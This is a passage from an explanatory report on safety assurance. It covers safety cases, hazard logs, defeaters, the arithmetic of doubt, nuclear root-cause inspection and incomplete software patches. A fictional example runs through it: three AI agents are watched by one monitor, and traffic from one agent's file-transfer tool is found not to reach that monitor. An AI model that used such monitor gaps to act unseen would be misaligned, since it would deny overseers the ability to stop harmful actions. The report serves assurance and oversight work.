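# Closing individual gaps and judging the risk that remains across a portfolio in safety assurance

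## What are a safety case, a gap, a closure and a residual risk?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military equipment, and some developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt them. The developer makes the argument, reviewers look for flaws in the system or the argument, engineers work through the resulting list of problems, and someone in authority decides whether the system may operate. This work is called safety assurance. The word "closed" often causes difficulty in it, because a project can close every problem on its list and still have a system that is too dangerous to run. The list may have been incomplete, or "closed" may have meant only that someone had finished a task.

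Safety cases originated in Britain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates them to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident of the same period, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Each time, the regulator moved from detailed rules to goals and left the operator to show how the system met them, on the theory that the people who build a system understand it best. The wide adoption of this approach is weak evidence that it works better. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed useful, without conclusive evidence that they were, and that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

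### Claim, argument and evidence

Under the standard definition, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces this definition in ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance on equipment safety. Other authors write "safe enough" or, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), "acceptably safe". Nobody promises zero risk, so every safety case leaves some risk that somebody has to accept.

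In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a small example, which they do not claim would be sufficient for a real system. In the example, a developer wants to offer an AI model to anyone with a free online account.

- The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. The sketch makes this precise: risk is unacceptable if the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year.
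- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The developer splits this into smaller claims, one for each dangerous capability, that the model stays below a red line.
- The evidence includes test results, a report from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a record of how other experts chose the red lines.
- The scope states the conditions under which all this holds. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

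The argument matters more than the list might suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate claims about what the evidence is from claims about what it means in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a two-page summary of their method for building safety cases. "The model failed every task in our test" is a claim of the first kind, and "the model lacks this capability" is a claim of the second. The argument has to justify the step from the first to the second, and also the step from the red lines to the top claim. If the developer forgot a route to mass harm when drawing the red lines, the model can stay below all of them and the top claim can still be false.

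Buhl and colleagues also treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and they require the claim to be about an outcome. "We tested it with the best available methods" describes a process, and it could be true of a dangerous system.

### Who writes it, who reviews it, who decides

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to build, buy, license or deploy the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that for an aircraft, the case supports the decision to grant authority to operate.

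The Ministry of Defence defines what each signature on a report means. A signatory who "agrees" the report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. One who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. Under the ASEMS guidance, authorisation means that the project followed due process and addressed all *identified* risks, which is a narrower claim than saying the system is safe. A case can also conclude that the system is not safe enough, which the Ministry treats as a valid result. The Duty Holder, who is accountable for the equipment in use, then decides whether to use it anyway.

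AI developers are still settling which decision a safety case should support. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines say that several senior managers should review each case and that each should be able to veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover this kind of training but not internal or public deployment. Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model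 needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and from there to release. Approval at one of these stages applies only to that stage.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a known shortfall in a safeguard, in the evidence or in the argument of a safety case. A finding is a review's record of a gap, with an identifier and a status. There are four kinds of gap, and they need different repairs.

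An untreated hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm and that nobody has safeguarded against. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function. The engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as typical. In their account, the failures behind modern aircraft accidents occurred when people decided what the safety requirements should be, and no accident came from a failure to check that the system met them.

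A weak safeguard exists but works unreliably or does not cover everything it should. Repairs of this kind can introduce new hazards. For example, if engineers install fire suppression in an electronics bay, they then have to ask what happens when the suppression system fails.

Sometimes the safeguard may be good, but nobody has shown that it is. The gap is then missing evidence, and more testing may be enough to close it. The Ministry of Defence lets a project pass a milestone with information missing, under "caveats" that limit how people may use the equipment. The project then has to work out who needs to know about the limits, who will enforce them, and whether several caveats might interact and make things worse.

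A flaw in reasoning is the hardest to see in a list of findings, because every item of evidence can be sound while the conclusion does not follow from it. The forgotten route to mass harm in the example above is such a flaw. In the literature, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step is called a "defeater", and a reviewer must either see it refuted or knowingly accept it. Repairing the reasoning may require no change to the system, but it can invalidate other claims that used the same step. The Ministry therefore wants a project to question the whole safety case when new evidence undermines a previously accepted argument.

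One fault can be several of these at once. A smoke detector with a dead battery is a weak safeguard. If nobody ever tested it, evidence was also missing, and if the safety case treated buying detectors as proof that they work, the reasoning was flawed. Replacing the battery fixes only the weak safeguard.

### The hazard log and the life of a finding

Projects record all this in a hazard log, a register of hazards, their safeguards and their status. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes it as a live document that starts early in a project and stays with the system for its whole life. The log covers accidents that could happen as well as those that already have. One administrator can edit it, and others who need it can read it.

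An entry begins when someone identifies a hazard through analysis, after an incident or in a review. Staff work out the sequence of events that could turn it into an accident and evaluate the risk. They agree on safeguards and give each one an owner, who may be the contractor for a design change, a training authority for a course, or the users for an operating procedure. They also look for linked hazards. When the owners have finished their work and someone has confirmed it, the administrator records a formal closure citing the evidence. A review finding usually follows the same path on a smaller scale, in which it is opened, assigned, fixed, checked and closed.

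Under the Ministry's rules, staff should keep a hazard "open" until they have confirmed that *all* its safeguards are satisfactorily in place. These may include a procedure that nobody will write until long after the design is finished. Staff should never delete an entry. If a hazard turns out not to matter, they close it and mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with a justification that later readers can check.

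Under this division of labour, only the authority with overall responsibility for safety owns a whole hazard, because a hazard normally has safeguards of several types. Each task's owner can truthfully report it finished even though nobody has yet judged the hazard.

### Two meanings of "closed"

A closure is the decision that a finding needs no further action, and the record of that decision. People make this decision on two quite different grounds: someone completed the action, or the risk is now acceptable.

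The status field in ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guidance page, distinguishes the state of the work from the judgement about risk. A record may be newly opened, awaiting confirmation of its mitigation, or "ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable"). ALARP is the judgement about risk, and roughly means that reducing the risk further would take effort out of all proportion to the gain.

Closure and residual risk are easy to confuse. Chambers' *hazard log*, an entry in a consultancy's glossary, illustrates the columns of a log with a sample about the Space Shuttle, whose propellant tank could shed foam at launch. Under measures taken, the sample records that the mission plan passed an inspection to check that it now included a procedure for inspecting the heat shield. Under residual risk, it says "None". Yet it also lists, among other necessary actions, an investigation into how to stop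 the foam from detaching. This is only a teaching example, but the completed action was a change to a document, which cannot bring the risk from falling foam to zero.

Neither meaning implies the other. A project can complete every practicable action and find the risk still "Unacceptable". The Ministry refers such cases to senior officers, who must agree in writing to the circumstances in which they will tolerate the exposure. Conversely, staff may close a hazard as "not considered credible" without adding any safeguard. A hazard closed as "out of scope" may be real but belong to another project, which then has to take it on.

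### What remains, and at which level

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and fixes are in place. The term applies first to a single hazard, but decision-makers rarely decide about single hazards. They approve a ship, a training run or a product, which involves many hazards. A portfolio is the set of hazards, safeguards, systems or models covered by one risk judgement. The overall residual risk is the risk that remains across everything in the portfolio, judged together.

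Older industries build this wider judgement into their procedures. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only in its role in a specific airplane, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings. They say that one cause of failure in complex systems is drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm alone. The Ministry of Defence requires a project to reconcile the safety cases of sub-systems with the safety case for the whole system.

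A reader can take the word "closed" at three levels. At the level of the fault, it means that the particular defect is gone. At the level of the hazard, it means that the remaining risk from this source of harm is acceptable, whichever defects might lead to it. At the level of the decision, it means that the overall residual risk of everything covered is acceptable. If a log shows only "closed", readers have to guess which meaning its author intended, and busy readers tend to assume a broader one than the author meant.

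### Three agents and one monitor

A fictional developer runs three AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. One writes and runs code, one answers customers' messages, and one orders supplies and pays invoices. Each acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment interface. A single monitoring service receives a copy of the traffic from all three agents' tools and alerts an on-call employee, who can stop the agent. The safety case for the deployment relies on the claim that an employee will notice a seriously harmful action in time to stop it. Management uses the case to decide whether to keep all three agents in service for the next quarter.

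A review then finds that traffic from the coding agent's file-transfer tool never reaches the monitor. The reviewers record this as finding 17. It looks like a weak safeguard, but evidence was also missing, because nobody had tested each tool's connection. The step in the argument from "the monitor is running" to "the monitor receives everything" was therefore unsupported. An engineer reroutes the tool's traffic and sends a test transfer, which appears in the monitor.

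| Question | Level | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does traffic from the file-transfer tool reach the monitor? | Fault | Settled for the tool as tested |
| Did the coding agent send out anything harmful before the fix? | Hazard | Open; someone must search other records |
| Does the monitor flag a harmful transfer once it receives one? | Hazard | Open |
| Does the on-call employee respond in time? | Hazard | Open |
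| Could the coding agent send the same files out through another tool? | Hazard | Open |
| Does traffic from every other tool of the three agents reach the monitor? | Decision | Open |
| What protects the company if the monitor fails for all three agents at once? | Decision | Open |
| Is the overall residual risk acceptable for the next quarter? | Decision | Open |

The fix was still necessary, since a monitor can't check traffic it never receives. It may also have affected the other two agents, because the shared service now has more traffic to process. If that delays its alerts, repairing the coding agent's tool has slightly weakened the safeguard on the agent that pays the invoices.

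## What does resolving one objection prove about the whole argument?

Finding 17 was an objection to one step in the fictional developer's safety case, and the engineer answered it by rerouting the file-transfer tool's traffic. Support for the top claim now depends on the other steps in the argument and on the remaining objections.

### Kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock introduced the idea of a defeater and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think a claim does not follow from the support given for it, although the claim may still be true.

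Suppose the developer argues that an employee will respond to every alert because someone is always on call. "Nobody was on call last Sunday night" rebuts the claim that someone is always on call. "The person on call may be asleep" undercuts the step from being on call to responding. Later authors added the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes it as a reason a statement about the evidence would be wrong. For example, staff might have filled in the on-call roster after the fact.

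These objections need separate answers. Even if the developer proves that somebody was on call last Sunday, that person may have slept through the alerts.

### One defeater from start to finish

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has explicit rules for handling defeaters. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treats an argument as a tree that runs from evidence at the bottom to the top claim. At each step, one or more subclaims support a parent claim, and the developer must show that if all the subclaims are true, the parent must be true too. A "side claim" states the conditions under which the step works.

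*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) follows a defeater through a small example in which an electrician has installed a light. The top claim is that the light is OK. It is supported by claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and by a side claim that nothing else needs checking. We assume that all four supporting claims start with good support.

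1. A reviewer raises a doubt about the side claim, because the light may work now and fail soon.
2. The reviewer investigates by listing the ways in which this could happen. The bulb might wear out, or the switch or the wiring might fail. Any one of these would be enough to confirm the defeater.
3. The bulb turns out to be a long-lived LED, which refutes the first possibility. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the defeater remains unresolved.
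4. The developers conclude that future failure is a valid concern. They change the case so that "OK" includes working for a specified time, and they add an argument about the future. They then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for later reviewers.

If the reviewer had shown that the switch and the wiring would last too, the defeater would have been false and the original argument would have stood unchanged. If the wiring had proved faulty, the electrician would have had to change the light itself. The owner could also have decided that an early failure was a tolerable nuisance and accepted the defeater as a residual doubt.

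Until one of these things happens, the top claim counts as unsupported. Assurance 2.0 marks every claim true, false or unsupported. A parent claim is normally marked true only if all its subclaims and its side claim are true. An unrefuted defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the defeater yet and even if other evidence favours the claim. In the example, the side claim becomes unsupported, and therefore so does the claim that the light is OK. In a larger case, the mark would pass up from claim to claim until it reached the top. The developers can no longer use their argument to justify these claims, but the claims could still be true, and the light may well last for years.

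Refuting one defeater therefore restores the top claim only if no other unresolved defeater remains beneath it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that each step is sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, so an argument that nobody has challenged gets the same "true" mark as one that survived a thorough challenge. They also mark a doubt "false" whether it has been refuted or accepted as residual. They call an argument "closed" when it has no missing parts and no active defeaters, so a closed argument can still contain justified doubts.

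### The claim that the list is complete

Most safety cases include the inference that a system is safe because engineers have treated hazards 1 to *n*. This doesn't follow, because someone could still be killed by a hazard missing from the list, or by two listed hazards that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

The missing premise is a side claim. For a step like this one, Bloomfield and Rushby require it to establish that the developers have identified all hazards and have considered them "both individually and in combination". If W stands for this side claim, T₁ for "hazard 1 is treated" and S for "the system is safe", the full step is:

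(W and T₁ and T₂ and … and Tₙ) implies S

Closing hazard 7 gives the developer T₇ but adds nothing to W. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting W with evidence that the team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis and applied it diligently. That evidence concerns the search for hazards, so a team could close any number of entries in its hazard log without strengthening it.

Work on one hazard can even weaken W. A fix can create an interaction that nobody has analysed, as when the rerouted traffic slows the monitor's alerts for the other two agents. A hazard found late also gives reason to suspect that the earlier search missed others, and closing that hazard does not remove the suspicion.

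### Adding up the doubts

Some simple probability shows how much this matters. Let confidence in a claim be the probability that an assessor gives to its being true, and let doubt be one minus confidence. If the premises together imply that the system is safe, then the system can be unsafe only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things is true is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This gives the "sum of doubts":

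doubt(S) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(T₁) + … + doubt(Tₙ)

An invented system has ten hazards. The assessors have 1% doubt about the treatment of each of the first nine, 5% about the tenth, and 10% about the side claim. The engineers then improve the safeguard against the tenth hazard until the 5% doubt also falls to 1%.

| Source of doubt | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hazards at 1% each | 9% | 9% |
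| The tenth hazard | 5% | 1% |
| The side claim | 10% | 10% |
| Most doubt there can be about "the system is safe" | 24% | 20% |

The fix removes four fifths of the doubt about the tenth hazard but only a sixth of the total. If the engineers then removed all remaining doubt about the ten hazards, the limit would still be 10%, because that work doesn't address the side claim.

The calculation assumes that the premises imply the conclusion, that the assessors' percentages are right, and that fixing one hazard leaves the other doubts unchanged. It allows for the worst case, in which no two doubts ever come true together, so it does not require the doubts to be independent. Any overlap would make the real doubt smaller. If the claims were independent, the assessors could multiply their confidences instead, which gives about 22% doubt before the fix and 19% after. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that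 it is easy to assume independence wrongly. For example, an engineer may claim separately that programs cannot take each other's processor time and cannot touch each other's memory, when both claims depend on the same operating system kernel.

A 24% doubt is also very different from a 24% chance of an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubt that a system is free of dangerous faults by the chance that a faulty system fails on a given use. If a faulty system would fail once in 1,000 uses, 24% doubt gives a failure probability of about one in 4,000 per use. Adding up accident risks across several systems is a separate calculation.

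In large arguments, the sum of the doubts quickly becomes useless as a limit on doubt in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every step has four premises and every premise at the bottom carries 1% doubt. The limit is 4% after one level, 16% after two, 64% after three and 100% after four. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had the same difficulty with part of an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, yet they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially where a component depends on a judgement about the future.

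In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum of doubts for general use, because subclaims can do different jobs. If two different kinds of test look for the same fault, the second should raise confidence, but the sum counts it as another source of doubt. The inequality is still correct, but the limit it gives is often too loose to be useful. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of step. A weak side claim is still a problem under this method. For a step from test results to what they mean, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the side claim, so no number of good results can raise confidence in the step above that figure.

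### Why three out of four doubts is not 75%

In eliminative argumentation, engineers build the whole safety case by listing defeaters, or reasons why the system might be unsafe, and trying to refute each one. Francis Bacon proposed this way of establishing scientific theories in 1620, and *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, made it a basis for judging confidence in safety cases. In his 2015 slides, Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and says it increases as engineers eliminate doubts.

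This makes it tempting to keep score. Suppose reviewers list four doubts about whether an employee will stop a harmful action in time:

- Some traffic may never reach the monitor.
- The monitor may not recognise a harmful action.
- The alert may go to the wrong phone.
- Nobody may be on call at night.

The developer eliminates the first three of the four doubts, leaving only the doubt about whether anyone is on call at night. The agents work all night, so if nobody is on call, every harmful action they take during those hours will still go unstopped. Saying that three quarters of the doubts are gone gives each the same weight, but the last one may be enough to defeat the claim by itself.

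The fraction also depends on how reviewers write the list. If they split the doubt about the wrong phone into five doubts about five phones, the developer has eliminated seven out of eight, or 88%, without doing any more work. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people can game the count in this way. The fraction also leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of, so a careless review with a short list can produce a better score than a careful one. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters the way people judge a hazard analysis, by the method and how diligently it was applied rather than by how many were found.

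Eliminative argumentation doesn't need the score. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers accept a claim only when they have eliminated all its defeaters, so eliminating three out of four is not enough. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other machinery, reports that it switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after using Bayesian networks, a probabilistic method, in earlier cases. It says the approach is not quantitative but lets people doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence, and seems to make the case more honest. This is a vendor's impression of its own work, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison of the two methods would be.

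### Which doubts may remain?

Developers can't resolve every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can survive two faults. Experience may suggest that two is enough for any mission, but a third fault could always occur. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept such a doubt if they do so deliberately and record the decision in the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by where they enter the argument. A step may leave something out, as with the third fault. The evidence may have a small but systematic weakness, for example when an automatic code checker raises many alarms and fallible people decide which ones are false. Or the justification for a step may be somewhat unconvincing. They show that the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts from these three sources. They do not allow developers to accept a suspicion that a step is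 wrong, and require someone to investigate and eliminate it.

Whether a developer may accept a doubt then depends on its risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by its consequences.

| Level | Risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold of concern | Eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Accept only while their number and combined severity stay below the threshold |
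| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Accept |

Under the middle row, a developer cannot accept a hundred doubts one by one just because each is small. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor doubts of one kind might be acceptable when a hundred are not. In the code-checking example, each wrongly dismissed alarm might hide a bug that appears very rarely, but together the bugs might cause failures too often. The developer would then need a better checker or a second kind of analysis.

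The rule relies on experts' judgement to set the threshold and estimate the risks, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the consequences of an undetected bug are very hard to estimate. The rule also applies to each category of minor doubt separately, so several categories could pass while their total risk exceeds the threshold. An error here would be easy to miss, because Bloomfield and Rushby leave accepted doubts out when they assess whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves. They acknowledge that this is odd, since the excluded doubts are the ones that might reveal a fault. They justify the exclusion on the grounds that the risk is insignificant, but that depends on the judgement used to classify each doubt.

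### Can anyone show that no credible doubt remains?

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the justification in a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that people have examined the objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining one could change the decision. An obvious objection is that nobody can ever know this.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the standard requires developers to identify their doubts and be confident that these will not change the decision, but not to eliminate them all. This is a good answer for known doubts, since a developer can write down the possibility of a third fault, estimate the risk and accept it.

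Requiring a safety case to be indefeasible is a weaker answer to doubts that nobody has thought of. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts its authors do not know about. They also concede that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, and that an argument over hazards really amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". If both statements are right, no real safety case fully meets the standard. People can still use it to decide when to stop looking, which is when nobody can name another credible doubt that would change the decision. The value of this rule depends on who was looking and how hard they tried. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

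### Do confidence numbers mislead?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, made the best-known case against the numbers. These two NASA researchers examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They first tried to reproduce each method's published example, to make sure that they understood it. Then they looked for a similar argument, often a variant of the same example, for which the method gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all the methods could give implausible results, which slightly overstates this.)

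Graydon and Holloway argue that one sensible answer cannot show that a method is reliable, but one absurd answer shows that it cannot be trusted in every case. Only two of the twelve proposals included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They also worry that decision-makers will trust an untrustworthy number because it appears rigorous.

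Bloomfield and Rushby first replied that the older methods use probability to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. Assurance 2.0 first uses logic to check soundness, then calculates confidence only for arguments that pass. At that point they had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. In the December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method is not susceptible to those counterexamples. This is progress, but a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give poor answers elsewhere. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, which would be much stronger evidence.

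Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Neither example shows whether a particular formula works.

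The two sides are closer on how to use the results. Bloomfield and Rushby use the calculated figure to compare versions of an argument and find its weak parts, not to decide whether a case is good enough. Researchers have begun to try Assurance 2.0 on AI, including in a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. Barrett and colleagues came to a similar view in their own trial, where they found credible numbers very hard to produce but thought the attempt improved the safety case. In the ten-hazard example, the team could see from the table, without having to believe the 24% figure, that the side claim deserves the next month of work.

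## What must be shown before a single gap counts as closed?

In the ten-hazard example, the engineers' repair cut the doubt about one hazard from 5% to 1%. The example took for granted that the repair worked. To justify a drop like that, the developer has to show five things:

1. Somebody has made the fix, in the place where the risk is.
2. The fix removes the cause.
3. The same fault is absent elsewhere.
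4. The fix causes no new fault.
5. The fix keeps working.

Most of the evidence on how fixes fail these tests comes from nuclear inspection and software security, which both keep detailed records of failed repairs.

### Somebody has made the fix

When a US nuclear plant has a significant safety problem, its operator must take corrective actions to keep it from happening again. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts an action as complete only when the operator has fully implemented it and NRC inspectors have confirmed that the work matches the plan the agency accepted. The NRC's Inspection Procedure 95001, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), requires inspectors to report completed actions as closed and planned ones as open, however good the plan is.

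In a supply chain, a company may finish a fix that has not yet reached anyone's device. In July 2022, a researcher reported a flaw in the driver for ARM's Mali graphics chip, which many Android phones use. ARM released a corrected driver in October, and in November Google discovered that attackers were using the flaw. Android's fix came in April 2023, nine months after the report, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). ARM could truthfully have closed the finding in October, even though Android had not yet released its fix. Beer (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, described a similar delay with another Mali flaw, which ARM had fixed while phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Google remained vulnerable.

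A fix can also be in place and not work. In 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers were already using. Stone (2021) recounts in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that the code demonstrating the flaw still worked on patched machines, and Microsoft had to release another patch in November. At a minimum, an engineer should repeat whatever exposed the fault, as OpenAI did when it replayed a past incident. For finding 17, the engineer did this with a test transfer.

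### The fix removes the cause

Repeating the original failure tests only one route to it. In June 2020, Microsoft patched a Windows printing component that had let attackers choose the memory addresses it copied data to and from. The patch replaced the addresses with offsets, which are distances from a starting point. Stone found that the patch changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but did not remove it. She sent Microsoft a working demonstration in September, and in January 2021 Microsoft released a patch that checked whether each copy stayed inside the memory set aside for the message.

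Apple's repair of an iPhone flaw was incomplete in a simpler way. Stone (2022) reports that the repaired code checked a size against a maximum but not against a minimum.

NRC inspectors use four criteria to judge whether a plant operator has found the root cause of a problem:

- The problem would not have occurred without it.
- The problem will not recur once the operator corrects it.
- Correcting it will also prevent similar problems.
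- The operator can realistically correct it.

The NRC also lists common mistakes, such as giving the effect a new name and calling it a cause, or naming the broken rule as the cause. With finding 17, someone could easily make the first mistake by writing "The tool had no connection to the monitor", which restates the finding, or the second by writing "An engineer broke the rule that every tool must have a connection". A better candidate for the cause is that the company lets a new tool go into service without anyone testing its connection. If the company changes that, the next tool will not have the same problem.

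The choice of repair also matters. The NRC warns that operators sometimes overuse new procedures and extra training, and asks inspectors to consider whether a design change would be better. The fictional developer could remind its engineers to test connections, or it could build the system so that a tool cannot start without a working connection.

Inspectors also look for repairs that depend on unstated assumptions, as Chrome's 2019 patch for a flaw in its JavaScript engine did. The engine could misjudge what type of value a loop counter would hold. The patch added a check based on the counter's starting value and the amount added in each round, and assumed that this amount stayed the same. An attacker could change it inside the loop, and Stone says that changing a couple of lines made the whole attack work again.

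### The same fault is absent elsewhere

US nuclear inspection divides this test into two parts. Extent of condition is how widely the same fault exists beyond where it was found. If a valve failed, the operator looks for other valves in the same state. Extent of cause is how widely the root cause has done damage, which may have taken quite different forms. If a bad maintenance procedure caused the failure, the operator checks everything else maintained the same way.

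The NRC gives an example in which workers misaligned a safety injection system, which pumps cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. The plant's fire-protection staff noticed that their equipment used the same tagging and alignment method, so the same root causes could affect it. A search limited to safety injection equipment would have missed this risk. The plant changed the fire-suppression procedure and trained the staff.

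Under the NRC's Procedure 95001, the operator investigates how far the problem and its causes extend, and inspectors challenge the result without repeating the work. For plants with worse performance, Procedure 95002, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), requires inspectors to assess both independently.

Inspectors can still accept a search that was too narrow. After an illegal shipment from the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State, an NRC employee formally disputed the agency's inspection report. The panel that examined the dispute agreed that other deficiencies had probably contributed to the shipment, including inaccurate survey records and insufficient procedures for cleaning up the spent fuel pool. The inspection report had discussed some of these deficiencies. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating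 Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel could not understand why inspectors had judged the operator's extent-of-condition review appropriate.

#### Twenty similar connections

Some arithmetic shows how much the unchecked cases can matter. Suppose the fictional developer's three agents have 20 tool connections, all configured in similar ways. The reviewers picked 4 at random and found 1 faulty, the file-transfer tool, which the engineer has repaired. How many of the 16 unchecked connections are faulty?

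The answer depends partly on what the reviewers believed beforehand. If they had no idea, they can use a uniform prior, which treats every possible faulty share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After checking *n* connections and finding *k* faulty, the expected faulty share of the rest is then:

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/3

One third of the other 16 connections is about 5.3, so before the repair the developer should have expected about 6.3 faulty connections in all. The engineer has fixed one of them. The same prior gives only about a 5% chance that the other 16 are all sound.

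| Connections checked | Faulty | Expected faulty share of the rest | Expected faulty connections among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 2.7 of 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 5.3 of 16 |
| 12 | 1 | 1/7 | 1.1 of 8 |

A uniform prior is pessimistic if the developer has good reason to think such faults are rare. Suppose the reviewers had expected about 5% of connections to be faulty, and believed this about as firmly as if they had already seen 18 sound connections and no faulty ones. After finding 1 faulty connection in 4, they should still expect about 1.3 faulty ones among the other 16, more than the engineer has repaired. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers chose the four connections at random. If they chose the file-transfer tool because somebody had already noticed missing records, the sample overstates the problem.

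With 20 connections, it makes sense to check the remaining 16. The arithmetic is more useful when there are thousands of configurations, too many to check them all.

#### Flaws that came back as variants

In software security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Project Zero counted how many of the zero-days detected in attacks were variants of flaws already known.

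| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| 2022, full year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

In the full-year count for 2022, 8 of the 17 variants were closely related to flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021. Defenders had seen the earlier attacks and vendors had released patches, but attackers were still able to exploit the variants.

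The worst example was Internet Explorer, whose script engine sometimes freed memory that a script was still using. Between December 2018 and January 2020, the same attacker was caught using the same method to exploit four variants of this flaw. Microsoft patched each one, then patched another variant in April 2020. Stone calls a patch "correct" if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and "comprehensive" if the vendor applies it everywhere it is needed, and she counts a patch as complete only if it is both. She says a comprehensive fix at the start would have forced the attacker to work harder or find new flaws.

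These percentages are shares of the flaws that attackers used. The share of patches that fail could be far smaller, because vendors patch many flaws that nobody ever exploits. Attackers also look for the easiest way in, so a few incomplete patches could account for many attacks. The categories differ slightly, since Stone's mid-2022 count covers variants of *patched* flaws while the full-year count covers variants of *reported* ones. Google offers four possible reasons for the rise since 2020, including less thorough patches but also defenders getting better at recognising variants.

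A newer report, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), lists 90 zero-days in 2025 but does not give the number that were variants.

### The fix causes no new fault

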